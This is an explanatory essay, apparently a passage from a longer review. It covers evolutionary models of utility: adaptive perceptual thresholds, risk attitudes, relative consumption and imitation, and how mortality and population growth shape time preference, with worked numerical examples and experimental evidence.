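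Suppose an organism has only one threshold, and an option's value is exactly at it. If the organism classes the option as high rather than low, it will choose it more often, both over worse options, which is a gain, and over better ones, which is a loss. The gains and losses balance when the threshold is at the average value. If most trees bear a little fruit and a few bear a great deal, the average is well above the median.

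Many thresholds divide the scale into narrow intervals. If an interval has width w and the density of outcomes there is f, both options fall in it with probability (fw)². The organism then chooses wrongly half the time, and two random points in the interval are w/3 apart on average, so the interval reduces expected fitness by f²w³/6. There are 1/w such intervals per unit of length, so the loss per unit of length is f²w²/6.

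Let u be the slope of utility. Intervals are narrow where utility is steep, so w is proportional to 1/u, and the total loss is proportional to

∫ f²/u² dy.

Utility can rise by only 1 in total, so extra slope in one place means less elsewhere. At the best design, a little extra slope would reduce the loss by the same amount wherever it was added, so f²/u³ must be constant. The slope u is therefore proportional to f^(2/3). If Nature minimised the number of mistakes instead, the integral would contain f²/u. Then f²/u² would have to be constant, and the slope would be proportional to f.

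So where outcomes are eight times rarer, the percentile rule makes utility eight times flatter, but Netzer's rule makes it only four times flatter. The organism rarely confuses two outcomes in such a region, but the intervals there are wide, so each mistake loses more fitness. Suppose that values below ½ are eight times as common as values above it, and that the organism has 90 intervals. The percentile rule puts 80 of them in the lower half and 10 in the upper half, while Netzer's rule puts 72 and 18. An organism that follows Netzer's rule makes 5% more mistakes than one that follows the percentile rule, but loses 23% less fitness.

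### How thresholds could move

Either rule requires thresholds that suit the current distribution, which may change much faster than selection can act. Robson and colleagues propose a simple way for the thresholds to adapt. Whenever an outcome lands in an interval, the thresholds on either side of that interval each move one small step inward.

A threshold moves up when an outcome lands in the interval just above it and down when one lands in the interval just below, so intervals become narrow where outcomes are common. The threshold stops drifting only when outcomes are equally likely to land in either interval, which is the percentile rule. The organism doesn't need to know anything about the distribution, or even where in an interval an outcome fell. Robson and colleagues prove that the thresholds settle arbitrarily close to their best positions if the steps are small enough.

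They tested the rule in a simulation with nine thresholds and steps of 0.0005. For the first 20,000 periods, all values between 0 and 1 were equally likely. The distribution then shifted to F(x) = x⁵, where F(x) is the share of outcomes below x, which raised the average outcome from 0.50 to 0.83. The mistakes and average utility in the table follow from the positions of the thresholds.

| | Lowest and highest threshold | Mistakes | Average utility |
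|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shift | 0.10 and 0.90 | 5% | 0.50 |
| Just after the shift | 0.10 and 0.90 | 13.7% | 0.87 |
| After the thresholds adjust | about 0.63 and 0.98 | about 5% | about 0.50 |

The shift makes the organism happier but worse at judging outcomes. Most outcomes now exceed most of the thresholds, so utility is high, but 41% of outcomes fall in the top interval, where the organism can't tell them apart. Once the thresholds adjust, the organism regains its judgement and loses the extra happiness. An outcome of 0.5, which had a middling utility before the shift, has the lowest possible utility after the adjustment.

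A second version of the rule comes close to minimising lost fitness. A threshold moves with a probability equal to the square root of the width of the interval where the outcome landed, so wide intervals narrow faster than they would if only their share of outcomes mattered. The thresholds settle when fw√w is the same for every interval, where f is the density of outcomes in the interval and w is its width. This makes w proportional to f to the power −2/3, as Netzer's result requires, though the match is exact only in the limit of many thresholds. An organism can find the median of a distribution by counting the outcomes on each side of a threshold, but it can't find the average this way.

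Under this second rule, happiness need not return to its old level. With many thresholds, the same shift would first raise average utility from 0.50 to 0.83, then let it settle at about 0.58. Long-run happiness depends on the shape of the distribution of outcomes but not on its scale, so doubling every outcome would make no lasting difference. A change for the worse could leave people happier in the long run if it also changed the shape. Robson and colleagues conclude that average happiness is an unreliable measure of whether a country's circumstances have improved.

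Large steps let the thresholds adapt quickly but keep them fluctuating, while small steps are precise but slow. Robson and colleagues suggest that the best size depends on how often circumstances change, which would explain why people take years to get used to a new place but much less time to adjust to the stakes in a poker game.

### A liking for rising incomes

Thresholds that move in small steps lag behind a steady trend. Suppose an organism has three thresholds, and all its possible outcomes rise by a tenth of a step each period. To keep up, each threshold must rise at the same average rate, so outcomes must land in the interval just above it 10 percentage points more often than in the interval just below. The four intervals then receive 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the outcomes, and average utility is 0.67. If outcomes fall at the same rate, the percentages reverse and average utility is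 0.33. With no trend, it is 0.50.

In a simulation by Robson and colleagues, rewards rose for 50,000 periods, jumped, and then fell as fast as they had risen. Average rewards were higher in the second half, but utility was lower, apart from a brief spike after the jump.

Robson and Robalino use this effect to help explain why wages rise with time spent at a firm. The usual explanation is that firms train workers first and then pay them more to keep them. Robert Frank and Robert Hutchens argued in 1993 that this doesn't fit airline pilots, who get most of their training in the military, or intercity bus drivers, who have little room to improve. Both still earn more the longer they stay. A preference for rising consumption would explain this if workers foresee how their utility will adapt. But a worker with that preference could take higher pay early and save some of it, so the explanation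 seems to require that people find saving difficult.

Some experiments give more direct evidence that recent experience affects how good a reward seems. Robson cites a 1949 experiment in which David Zeaman switched rats from a small reward to a large one. The rats ran faster than they would have if the reward had always been large, and rats switched from a large reward to a small one ran more slowly than if it had always been small. In a 2017 experiment by Khaw and colleagues, people bid more for an item when the items they had recently seen were worth less. Habit formation, a standard assumption in economics, predicts much the same results, so they don't favor the threshold explanation over it.

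An organism that ranked whole income streams by average utility might choose a poor but rising stream over a better but falling one, and so lose fitness. This preference for growth is a side effect of the adjustment rule, which makes choices between two present options nearly optimal. Selection would have acted against the preference only if our ancestors often had to choose between such streams. That seems unlikely for foragers who had to eat most of their food soon after they found it.

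### From perception to gambles

In many environments, middling outcomes are common and extreme ones rare. Utility is then S-shaped, steepest in the middle and flatter at both ends. Suppose the yields of the trees an organism meets follow a bell curve with a mean of 100 units and a standard deviation of 20, and the organism's utility is the percentile rank of the yield. The organism will choose an even chance of 60 or 80 units over a sure 73, although the gamble averages only 70. But it will choose a sure 127 over an even chance of 120 or 140, although the gamble averages 130. It seeks risk when yields are low and avoids risk when they are high, much as people do in prospect theory. Which yields count as low depends on the environment, so if the average rose to 200, the organism would come to seek risk at 130.

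Netzer offered this as an evolutionary explanation of S-shaped attitudes to risk, but the argument has a gap. The thresholds are best for choosing between two certain outcomes. An organism that used the same scale for gambles would lose three units of fitness in each of the examples. Robson's organism with two hunting grounds did well because it added up fitness itself. If it added up percentile ranks instead, it would sometimes settle on the worse ground.

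Netzer, Robson and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Perception*, try to close this gap. In their model, a person perceives a gamble through many signals. Each signal is one possible payoff, transformed by a curved encoding function, with random noise added. The person then has to estimate the gamble's value from these signals.

Suppose the encoding function is the square root and a gamble pays 4 or 100 with equal probability. Half of the signals are close to 2 and half are close to 10. Someone who knows that there are two payoffs will average each group separately, recover 4 and 100, and value the gamble correctly at 52. Someone who thinks that the gamble always pays the same amount will attribute the differences to noise and average all the signals to get 6, which corresponds to a payoff of 36. That person looks risk-averse, and would still look so after a million signals, because averaging more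 signals reduces the noise but doesn't correct the belief that there is only one payoff.

So the encoding function acts as a utility function for gambles only when the person misreads them. The share of signals about each payoff then replaces that payoff's probability. If three-quarters of the signals concern the low payoff, perhaps because of an alarming advertisement, the average signal is 4 and the gamble seems worth 16.

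People can also understand a gamble only partly. In an example from Netzer and colleagues, a traveller considering baggage insurance distinguishes damage from no damage, but not degrees of damage. An advertisement about total loss will raise this traveller's estimate of the typical damage. Drawing attention to damage in general will not, since the traveller already separates damage from no damage and gives each the correct probability.

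The model predicts that attitudes to risk weaken with experience, as several experiments have found. It also predicts that they are stronger under time pressure, because people who collect few signals rely more on what they already expected. The evidence on time pressure is mixed. Kirchler and colleagues found in 2017 that it made people more risk-averse about gains and more risk-seeking about losses, but a 2013 experiment by Kocher, Pahlke and Trautmann found no increase in risk aversion.

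The strongest evidence comes from a 2023 experiment by Ryan Oprea, which Netzer and colleagues also cite. Subjects valued gambles and "mirrors" of those gambles, which paid the gamble's average payoff for certain but required the same arithmetic to work out. If people avoided gambles because they disliked risk, they should have valued the mirrors correctly, but they valued the two almost identically. This suggests that much of what looks like a taste for or against risk comes from difficulty combining payoffs, although it doesn't show that people combine them by averaging signals.

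#### Why the encoding would be curved

Netzer and colleagues also derive the best encoding function, assuming it evolved while our ancestors understood the gambles they faced. With many signals, perceptual errors are small and change a choice only when the gamble and the safe alternative are almost equally good. The encoding should therefore be most precise for payoffs that occur in these near-ties. If payoffs cluster symmetrically around a typical value, the best function is S-shaped, though less strongly than for choices without risk.

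The model also gives a reason to overweight small probabilities, as people do in prospect theory. A likely extreme payoff makes a gamble clearly good or clearly bad, so when two options are nearly tied, any extreme payoffs tend to be unlikely. The S-shaped function is flat at extreme payoffs and measures them poorly. A person can compensate by paying more attention to unlikely payoffs than their probabilities warrant. The extra attention does no harm unless the person misreads the gamble, in which case it becomes a bias.

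This account holds only if our ancestors read most gambles correctly and modern people often misread them because the environment has changed. If misreading had always been common, selection should have made the encoding function straighter, because misreading causes large mistakes that more information would not correct. Netzer and colleagues leave open which function would have been best in that case.

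### Evidence from monkeys

Stauffer, Lak and Schultz (2014), in *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility*, used gambles to measure two monkeys' utility curves, which were S-shaped. They started with an even chance of 0.1 or 1.2 ml of juice. On one day, a monkey valued this gamble as highly as a sure 0.76 ml, which put 0.76 ml halfway up the utility scale. They then split each half of the scale in the same way to fill in the rest of the curve. Both monkeys sought risk when a gamble offered 0.1 or 0.4 ml and avoided it when a gamble offered 0.9 or 1.2 ml.

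The experimenters then recorded 83 dopamine neurons while the monkeys received the outcomes of three gambles. The two outcomes of each gamble were 0.3 ml apart, so a win always brought 0.15 ml more than the gamble's average. The neurons responded about twice as strongly to a win in the middle gamble, where the utility curve was steepest, as to a win in the other two (1.4 compared with 0.7 and 0.6, in standardised units). If they had tracked the amount of juice, they would have responded equally to all three wins. Responses to losses showed no clear pattern, perhaps because these neurons fire slowly at rest and have little room to slow down further.

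These recordings add to the evidence that the brain represents utility, but they are much weaker evidence about why the slope is steepest in the middle, because the experimenters did not vary how common each amount of juice was.

Two results from Stauffer and colleagues also count against rapid adjustment. The neurons did not adapt to the individual gambles, although earlier work had found that dopamine neurons adapt to the range of rewards. When Stauffer and colleagues measured utility between 0 and 0.5 ml, they found only the lower, risk-seeking part of the original curve. If the monkeys' thresholds had moved into the smaller range, the curve should have changed shape. But the monkeys had been through more than 10,000 trials with each gamble, so a scale that adjusts slowly could have settled on the full range by then.

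Neurons elsewhere in the brain do seem to adjust to the options on offer. Robson describes a 1999 experiment by Tremblay and Schultz on monkeys that preferred reward A to B and B to C. When B was paired with C, the signal for B increased activity in many neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. When B was paired with A, those neurons responded to B as they had to C. Netzer and colleagues support Netzer's more specific claim about the curve with a 2023 study by Schaffner and colleagues, in which Netzer's function fitted neural data better than functions derived from other objectives.

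### Evidence from human choices

Changing which payoffs are common gives a more direct test. Frydman and Jin (2020) did this in two preregistered experiments in *Efficient Coding and Risky Choice*, published in 2022. Subjects repeatedly chose between a certain amount and a lottery, and the experimenters controlled how often different amounts appeared. Subjects weren't told the distribution but could learn it as they chose.

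In the first experiment, choices responded more strongly to payoffs that appeared more often. Subjects were also faster and more accurate at judging which of two numbers was larger when they had seen those numbers frequently. Because this task involves no risk, a change in taste for risk can't explain the result. In the other experiment, Frydman and Jin made large payoffs more common. They report that subjects then perceived the lottery's upside more accurately and took more risks.

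Hertel, Igan and Smith (2023), in *On the dynamics of the responses in Frydman and Jin (2022)*, reanalysed the data and dispute these conclusions. If subjects were learning which payoffs were common, the effect should have grown over the first experiment, but Hertel and colleagues found no evidence that it did. The effect was also no longer statistically significant after they accounted for the amounts in the previous trial. They therefore attribute it to recency, meaning that people respond to what they have just seen. In the second experiment, they found that subjects were less sensitive to the more frequent values, the opposite of what efficient coding predicts.

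The first criticism is a bigger problem for Frydman and Jin's model, in which people learn a distribution by updating their beliefs, than for the adjustment rule of Robson and colleagues. Under that rule each outcome moves the thresholds, so with large steps the latest outcomes matter most and adjustment may be complete within a few trials. But even then, outcomes before the last one should have some effect. If the result from the second experiment holds up, it would be a problem for both models. The summary of the reanalysis does not dispute the findings from the number-comparison task, and for now they are the firmer evidence that people discriminate better among values they meet often.

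Later work applies the same idea to probabilities. Frydman and Jin (2023), in *On the Source and Instability of Probability Weighting*, found that people's valuations of lotteries were more sensitive to the probabilities they expected to see often. This suggests that the weights people give to probabilities, like their utility for payoffs, are not fixed. *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function in Human Representation* (2025) likewise traces these weights to how people represent probabilities rather than to a separate taste for long shots.

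## Caring about what others have

In Rayo and Becker's model, an organism compares itself with its peers after the outcome, to separate the effects of its own choices from those of shocks that hit everyone. Other people's consumption can also be informative before a choice is made. If the neighbours are eating freely from their stores in late winter, they may have seen signs that the herds are about to return.

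Samuelson (2004), in *Information-Based Relative Consumption Effects*, builds a theory on this use. A relative consumption effect occurs when a person's satisfaction with their own consumption appears to depend on how much others consume. In Samuelson's model, Nature builds these effects into organisms' preferences to compensate for some information they lack about their environment.

What the neighbours eat doesn't affect the organism's own fitness and matters only as a clue to something hidden. As Rayo and Robson describe the model, the organism misreads this clue because it misjudges how precise its own signal is compared with its neighbours'. If it overrates its own signal, it learns too little from its neighbours, and a taste for keeping up with them can offset the mistake.

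A made-up example shows how. An organism has to decide how much of its store to eat, and its fitness falls with the square of the distance from the ideal amount. Its own observations suggest 6 units. A neighbour, relying on equally good observations, eats 10. The best choice is therefore 8, but the organism thinks its own observations are three times as reliable as the neighbour's and arrives at 7. Suppose Nature gives it the utility function

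U = fitness − ½(x − 10)²,

where x is the amount it eats and 10 is the amount the neighbour eats. The organism now minimises (x − 7)² + ½(x − 10)², which leads it to eat 8.

The repair is perfect here because the organism makes only one kind of mistake. Suppose that half the time it weighs the two observations correctly and arrives at 8 by itself. In those cases, the same taste pushes it to 8.67. If it has to use one taste for both situations, the best multiplier is 0.3 instead of ½, and it eats 7.69 when it makes the mistake and 8.46 when it doesn't. Rayo and Robson note that Samuelson concentrates on second-best solutions of this general kind. Nöldeke and Samuelson (2005) published a five-page correction to Samuelson's article under the same title, and the article's formal results are best read alongside it.

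### Copying an action without seeing the reason

Rayo and Robson's version involves no misjudgement. Two individuals, a leader and a follower, face the same local environment and choose one after the other. Each has a private observation, and the follower also sees the leader's choice but not the leader's observation. As before, Nature's own estimate can reach them only through their utility functions.

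Suppose Nature's estimate of the ideal amount is 12, the leader's is 6 and the follower's is 3, and all three are equally precise. The leader's best choice is 9, the average of 12 and 6. As in the earlier example about fat, a taste for amounts close to 12 produces this choice.

The follower should choose the average of all three estimates, which is 7. The leader's 9 already combines two of them, so the follower can reach 7 by giving the 9 a weight of two-thirds and its own 3 a weight of one-third. The utility function

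U = fitness − 2(x − 9)²

does this, where 9 stands for whatever the leader chose. If the leader had observed 12 instead of 6, it would have chosen 12, and the follower would have chosen 9. The follower therefore moves two-thirds of a unit for each unit the leader moves.

The follower doesn't need to understand why the leader acted as it did. It also no longer needs a separate taste for the ancestral amount, because the leader's choice carries that information. Rayo and Robson prove more generally, under the conditions of their main theorem, that when the leader chooses more, the follower's best choice also rises. They call this a "keeping up with the Jones's" effect.

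The theorem is about what people do. Selection for good choices can explain why people imitate their neighbours, but it doesn't determine whether they resent them. The follower's taste expands to −2x² + 4x(leader's choice) − 2(leader's choice)². The last term does not depend on x, so removing it would not change any decision, but it would change how the follower feels. With the term, a follower who has chosen less than the leader feels worse when the leader has more. Without it, the follower feels better.

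#### Snakes and flowers

Imitation becomes stronger as Nature's information improves. If a is the precision of Nature's estimate and b the precision of each individual's, the follower moves by

(a + b) / (a + 2b)

for each unit the leader moves. This is ½ when Nature knows nothing, ⅔ when all the estimates are equally precise, and ⅘ when Nature's is three times as precise as the others.

This is because a leader with a strong inherited taste hardly reacts to its own observations. When Nature's estimate is three times as precise as the leader's observation, that observation must change by four units to move the leader's choice by one. A small departure from the leader's usual behaviour is therefore a sign that it has seen something remarkable. But a stronger inherited taste also reduces the observation's influence on the follower. A one-unit change in the leader's observation moves the follower's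 choice by a third of a unit when all the estimates are equally precise, and by only a fifth when Nature's is three times as precise.

Rayo and Robson use this result to interpret experiments on fear in monkeys, including one published by Cook and Mineka in 1989. Monkeys have no inborn fear of snakes or flowers. They quickly learn to fear snakes if they see another monkey behave fearfully near one, but it is much harder to teach them to fear flowers this way. Rayo and Robson suggest that Nature has precise information about snakes and less precise information about flowers, so a monkey should respond more to another monkey's fear of a snake than to its fear of a flower.

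I don't think the model fits these experiments very well. If Nature has precise information that snakes are dangerous, a monkey with no one to copy should already be afraid of them, as the leader in the model would be. It is also unclear why Nature's information about flowers should be poor, since millions of harmless encounters are good evidence of harmlessness. A simpler reading is that monkeys inherit a readiness to learn that snakes are dangerous, and that seeing another monkey's fear triggers it. That would still combine inherited and local information, but it wouldn't depend on the formula.

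### Position as a means to something else

People may also care about their position because it helps them get other things they want. Cole, Mailath and Postlewaite (1992), in *Social Norms, Savings Behavior, and Growth*, start from the fact that markets do not allocate some things people want, such as spouses. If wealthier people attract wealthier partners, anyone who wants to consume more has a reason to care about their place in the wealth distribution.

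Postlewaite (2010), in *Social Norms and Preferences*, works through a two-period version in which nobody cares about rank for its own sake. Fathers decide how much to consume and how much to leave to their sons. The sons then compete for brides, whose endowments are evenly spread between 0 and 1, and couples share what they have. The richest son marries the richest woman, the next richest son the next richest woman, and so on.

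Suppose each father has 3 units of wealth, gets utility equal to the logarithm of his consumption, and gives his son's utility half the weight of his own. The son's utility is his bride's endowment plus the logarithm of his inheritance. If inheritance had no effect on marriage, every father would leave 1 unit. But if they all did, any father could find his son the richest bride by leaving slightly more. In equilibrium, bequests range from 1 to about 2.18, with a median of 1.86, even though all the fathers started with the same wealth.

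The competition makes all the fathers worse off. The pool of brides is the same however much the fathers save, so the extra saving cannot improve the average match. A father who leaves the minimum bequest gets his son the poorest bride. In equilibrium, every other father is exactly as well off as he is, because the cost of a larger bequest cancels out the benefit of a richer bride.

Cole and colleagues also describe a society with the same people and tastes but different rules. In this "aristocratic" arrangement, sons inherit their rank, and the highest-ranked men marry the richest women regardless of the men's wealth. A rich woman might prefer a richer man of lower rank, but if she married him, her son would lose his rank and his chance of marrying a rich woman. In some economies, this threat is enough to sustain the arrangement. Fathers still leave something for their sons to live on, but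 they no longer save to improve their sons' marriages, so in the example every father would leave 1 unit.

Postlewaite calls this kind of concern a "reduced form" preference, meaning that it follows from deeper preferences and from how other people will respond. It should change when the rewards change. Fathers should save more where people have similar wealth, because a slightly larger bequest overtakes more rivals. If others cannot observe wealth directly, people should also spend more on visible goods such as cars, especially in large towns or after a recent move.

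### Gambling for rank

In a 1992 article on status and the distribution of wealth, Robson examines how caring about one's rank in wealth, as well as wealth itself, affects attitudes to risk. A given gain in wealth raises a person's rank more when many people have similar amounts.

In a hypothetical town, 20% of households have between 0 and 10 units of wealth, 60% have between 10 and 12, and 20% have between 12 and 22, with households evenly spread within each group. Someone with 10 units is richer than 20% of the town. If they stake 2 units on a coin toss, they will be richer than either 80% or 16%, an average of 48%. Someone with 12 units is richer than 80%, and the same bet would take them to either 84% or 20%, an average of 52%. So a person just below the middle group has a reason to gamble even if each extra unit of wealth is worth less to them than the last, while a person just above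 it has a reason to avoid the bet. Gambling also spreads out the middle group's wealth, which gradually removes the reason to gamble.

Rank can also affect which risks people take. Postlewaite describes a 2001 model by the same three economists in which people choose between an investment whose return is the same for everyone and one whose return differs from person to person. If everybody puts all their money in the shared investment, their ranks cannot change. Someone who dislikes risk to their rank will therefore tend to invest as others do. This would happen even if everyone already knew exactly how risky each investment was, although it looks like learning from others.

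### Telling the accounts apart

The accounts lead to different predictions when other people's outcomes carry no information or when position brings no rewards. The table treats each motive as if it could respond to current conditions.

| Why people compare | Others' outcomes carry no information | Position wins nothing |
|---|---|---|
| To learn from others (Samuelson; Rayo and Robson) | Comparison stops | Comparison continues |
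| To win mates or resources (Cole and colleagues) | Comparison continues | Comparison stops |
| They value rank itself (Robson's 1992 starting point) | Comparison continues | Comparison continues |

An evolved taste may not respond to present conditions. If copying neighbours was usually informative, selection could have produced a taste for copying that persists even where it is useless, just as people still crave sugar when they have plenty to eat. Postlewaite points out that high-ranking members of many species get better access to food and mates, and that females who prefer high-ranking males may have high-ranking sons. A desire for rank itself could therefore have evolved and persisted after those rewards disappeared. This makes the table a better test of whether people are now pursuing information or prizes than of why they first came to care about what others have. Robson and Robalino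 note that shared risk is another possible origin, since it can make one person's best choice depend on what others choose.

#### A lottery with nothing to learn or win

An experiment by Bault, Coricelli and Rustichini (2007), which Postlewaite describes, comes close to removing both motives. Subjects chose between two lotteries, and after a spinner determined the result of each, they rated their feelings from −50 to 50. They played alone in one condition, and in the other they also saw what another player, actually a computer program, had chosen and won.

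The other player had no effect on what a subject could choose or earn. Subjects saw the results of both lotteries in both conditions, so they learned nothing new about the lotteries from the other player's result. Still, they felt worse about a bad result when the other player had done well than when they were alone, and better about a good result when the other player had done badly.

This is strong evidence that people's reactions to others are not always calculations about information or rewards, though it does not show which of the two produced the reaction in our ancestors. The pleasure at beating the other player fits a desire for rank more naturally than a taste for matching others, since someone who only wanted to match would dislike being ahead as much as being behind. But the imitation model only partly determines what people feel, so it is also consistent with this result.

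#### Pay and neighbours' incomes

Field evidence involves larger stakes than laboratory evidence but does not separate people's motives. Card, Mas, Moretti and Saez (2012), in *Inequality at Work*, told a randomly chosen group of University of California employees about a website that listed their colleagues' salaries, then surveyed both these employees and others. Among people paid less than the median for their unit and occupation, those told about the website were less satisfied with their pay and jobs, and more likely to say they would look for another job. Learning about the website did not make people paid above the median more satisfied. Differences in pay rank mattered more than differences in pay amount.

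The importance of rank favours the accounts based on position. Employees' interest in other jobs fits the information account equally well, because an employee who discovers that similar colleagues earn more learns something about their own potential pay. To separate the two kinds of account, an experiment would have to vary whether colleagues' pay was a good guide to the employee's own prospects.

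Luttmer (2005), in *Neighbors as Negatives*, compared Americans' reported happiness with average earnings in their area. Among people with the same income, those with higher-earning neighbours were less happy, by about as much as if their own income had fallen by a similar amount. The difference was larger among people who socialised more with their neighbours. If high local earnings were just good news about local opportunities, they should have made people happier. However, this wasn't a randomised experiment. The larger difference among people who socialise more could be because they see more of their neighbours' consumption or because they have more to gain from local status.

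The pay experiment also found that comparison mattered mainly to people who were behind. *Is Concern for Relative Consumption a Function of Relative Consumption?* reports a similar pattern in hypothetical choices, where people who consumed more than their society's average were generally less concerned about relative consumption. The follower's utility function in Rayo and Robson's example is symmetrical, so it doesn't explain this pattern. A contest for position could produce it if the rewards rose steeply up to the middle and then levelled off, but if most of the reward went to those at the top, people near the top should care more.

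Similar behaviour within a group is weaker evidence still, because it can arise without any concern for others' consumption. In an example from Postlewaite, Andy dislikes work and would prefer cheap restaurants, while Bob enjoys work and would prefer expensive ones. They eat out together and split the bill, so Andy spends more than he would like and Bob spends less. Andy then works more to pay for the meals, and Bob works less. An observer might wrongly conclude that each wants to be like the other.

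Postlewaite also cites a 1998 study in which he and David Neumark found that women's decisions to take jobs depended partly on whether their sisters had jobs. They interpreted this as a concern with relative family income, and tried to control for unobserved differences between families. But a woman can also learn from her sister's job what work is available and how it fits with family life, and the information account would predict that she responds to this.

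### Does culture decide what people compare?

Selection may have made people care about rank without determining what gives a person rank. Postlewaite finds it plausible that humans evolved to notice strength, speed or perhaps intelligence, but much less plausible that they evolved a desire for university degrees. A degree brings status if a society's most intelligent people tend to get one, and would bring less if they mostly went into sport. Amish communities without cars or household electricity live next to ordinary American towns, and nobody thinks a genetic difference explains why the two groups try to keep up with their neighbors in different ways.

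Schulz (2025), in *Intraspecific economics*, gives a more general reason for caution. Some philosophers argue that we can compare one person's utility with another's because human utility functions should be about as alike as human livers. Livers work in much the same way in everyone because selection favoured the same workings in all humans and because humans share recent ancestors. Schulz replies that this reasoning doesn't carry over directly to the mind, because cultural learning has played a crucial part in its development. He still thinks that an account in which genes, culture and technology evolve together can support some comparisons.

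Schulz's argument affects models that give everyone the same inherited taste, though it isn't about envy or imitation. A person could have learned both which others to watch and how much weight to give them. Postlewaite cites 2005 work by Fernández and Fogli in which second-generation American women's decisions about jobs and children reflected the culture of their parents' home country. The women all lived in the United States, so current economic conditions are unlikely to explain all of the differences between them. A genetic explanation also seems unlikely, because such habits change quickly.

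The information models can accommodate part of this objection. Rayo and Robson's follower copies the leader because the leader knows something useful, and in a society where useful knowledge is about degrees rather than hunting grounds, people could reasonably copy degrees. But Nature has to fix the follower's taste before birth, and it has to be a taste for matching a particular action. If the taste is instead for matching whatever successful people nearby do, culture determines most of what people want to match.

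A taste that general could explain almost any fashion, which makes it hard to test. Samuelson (2004) warned of this problem in *Recent Developments in Evolution and Economics*, a lecture from the same year as his article. He argued that an evolutionary explanation of a taste has to tell us more than that people have the taste and that there is a good evolutionary reason for it. An explanation of relative consumption could meet this standard by predicting where people will ignore their neighbours. The information account implies that people should ignore them most where their own observations have long been reliable and other people's have not. An account based on prizes implies that they should ignore them where rank has never helped anyone get a mate or food.

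## Mortality, population growth and the rate of time preference

People usually want benefits sooner. Economists measure this with the rate of time preference, the yearly rate at which people discount later benefits. Someone with a rate of 5% gives a benefit ten years away about 61% of the weight of the same benefit today. Impatience can evolve because selection favours the type whose population grows fastest, and that growth depends on when offspring arrive as well as how many there are.

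### Why earlier offspring count for more

Suppose animals of one type have two offspring at age one, animals of another type have three at age two, and all of them live long enough to breed. The second type has more offspring in a lifetime, but it triples only every two years, while the first doubles every year. After ten years, a founder of the first type has 1,024 newborn descendants and a founder of the second has 243. An offspring born later makes up a smaller share of the population because the population has grown in the meantime.

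The risk of death is another reason to reproduce early, since a parent that waits may die first. Robson and Robalino combine the two reasons in a model of a population with three adult ages. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be the expected number of offspring at ages one, two and three. Let S be the probability of surviving each year, which we assume is the same at every age, including the first year of life. Any such population eventually grows at a steady rate, with every age group G times as large each year as the year before.

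If there are n one-year-olds this year, there were n/G last year. Last year's two-year-olds were the survivors of the one-year-olds of the year before, so there were Sn/G² of them. By the same reasoning, there were S²n/G³ three-year-olds. This year's one-year-olds are the offspring of all three groups, reduced by the deaths of newborns:

n = S(x₁n/G + x₂Sn/G² + x₃S²n/G³).

Dividing by n gives

1 = Sx₁/G + S²x₂/G² + S³x₃/G³.

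Demographers call this the Euler–Lotka equation. It determines G, and the type with the highest G eventually outnumbers all others.

Each year of delay multiplies an offspring's contribution by S/G. A type that gives up one offspring this year must therefore have G/S extra offspring next year to grow as fast as before. Taking logarithms turns this ratio into a yearly rate:

rate of time preference = ln G − ln S = population growth rate + mortality rate.

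For example, suppose that half of the animals die each year, and that a survivor has two offspring at age two and four at age three. The right side of the equation is then 1 when G is 1, so the population is constant. One offspring at age two is worth two at age three, so a type that had three at age two and two at age three would do equally well. A type that had one at age two and five at age three would have six in total, as in the original example, but would shrink by about 5% a year.

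If food at each age affects fertility at that age, the same weights apply to food. The organism should then choose as if it multiplied each year's utility from food by a discount factor and added up the results. The factor shrinks at a constant rate unless mortality changes. Economists usually assume a formula of this kind, but here it follows from population growth. Because the weights depend on age, not on delay, someone who decides at 20 how to divide food between ages 40 and 41 has no reason to change the plan at 39, even if the discount rate varies over a lifetime.

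#### Why growth seems to drop out

Human populations cannot have grown quickly for long, because growth of 1% a year for 10,000 years would multiply a population by about 10⁴³. Average growth over the nearly two million years of human evolution must therefore have been very close to zero. This seems to leave only mortality to explain the rate of time preference.

Mortality alone implies a low rate of time preference. *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty* (Robson and Samuelson, 2008) cites estimates by Gurven and Kaplan, based on modern hunter-gatherers, that yearly mortality in our evolutionary past ranged from 1% at age ten to 4% at age sixty. The paper contrasts these figures with studies of living people that find rates of time preference as high as 12 to 20%.

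### Reproductive value

An individual's reproductive value is its expected contribution to the future population. The biologist R. A. Fisher measured it by the number of offspring the individual can still expect to have, with later births discounted for population growth. In the example with a constant population, a newborn has a value of 1, and an animal about to breed has a value of 2 at age one and 4 at ages two and three. The value rises at first because the animal has survived the dangerous years before its first offspring, and it falls to zero after its last offspring.

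As early as 1930, Fisher compared population growth to capital growing at compound interest, and the birth of a child to the loan of a life (Collins 2013, *Fisher on the evolution of time preference*).

Reproductive value matters for time preference when food affects survival, because a meal that saves an animal's life is worth more at an age when the animal still has many offspring to come. Reproductive value also lets us compare a benefit to a parent with a later benefit to a child.

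### The dispute over a 2% rate

Economists first applied these ideas to saving for one's descendants. *Malthusian Selection of Preferences* (Hansson and Stuart, 1990) models a population that rises to the maximum the environment can sustain. Selection then favours people who act as if they gave equal weight to the welfare of each person in every generation. They follow what economists call the golden rule, saving at the rate that gives the highest steady consumption across generations.

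In *Natural selection and saving*, Collins (2013) writes that the discount rate in this model reflects long-run population growth. Hansson and Stuart used European population growth since 1500 to put the rate between zero and a few per cent a year. Collins objects that the upper end of this range assumes preferences can evolve within a few centuries. He also notes that people in Western countries save much less than the golden rule requires.

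#### Rogers's mother and daughter

Rogers (1994), in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, obtained a more precise figure by adding kinship. Suppose a mother can use some food now or invest it for her daughter, who will receive the return at the age her mother is today. Both have the same reproductive value at that age, so age doesn't affect the comparison. But the daughter has a one-half probability of carrying any particular rare gene of her mother's. The investment therefore has to double to be worth making, or more than double if the population is growing.

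If a generation lasts T years, the yearly interest rate at which the mother is indifferent is

ln 2/T + population growth rate.

Rogers assumed zero population growth and a T of 28.9 years, the figure for Taiwan in 1906. This gives 2.4% a year, which he considered close to observed long-term real interest rates.

Rogers also used birth records from nineteenth-century Utah and a standard mortality table to work out how the rate of time preference should vary with age. He assumed that the benefit goes to whichever living relative would gain the most from it. A woman of 20 should discount the next five years at an average of 5.9% a year, but the years between 35 and 40 at only 0.7%. A benefit at 40 should have about 53% of the weight of the same benefit at 20. He concluded that young adults should be more impatient than their elders.

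#### What Robson and Szentes found wrong

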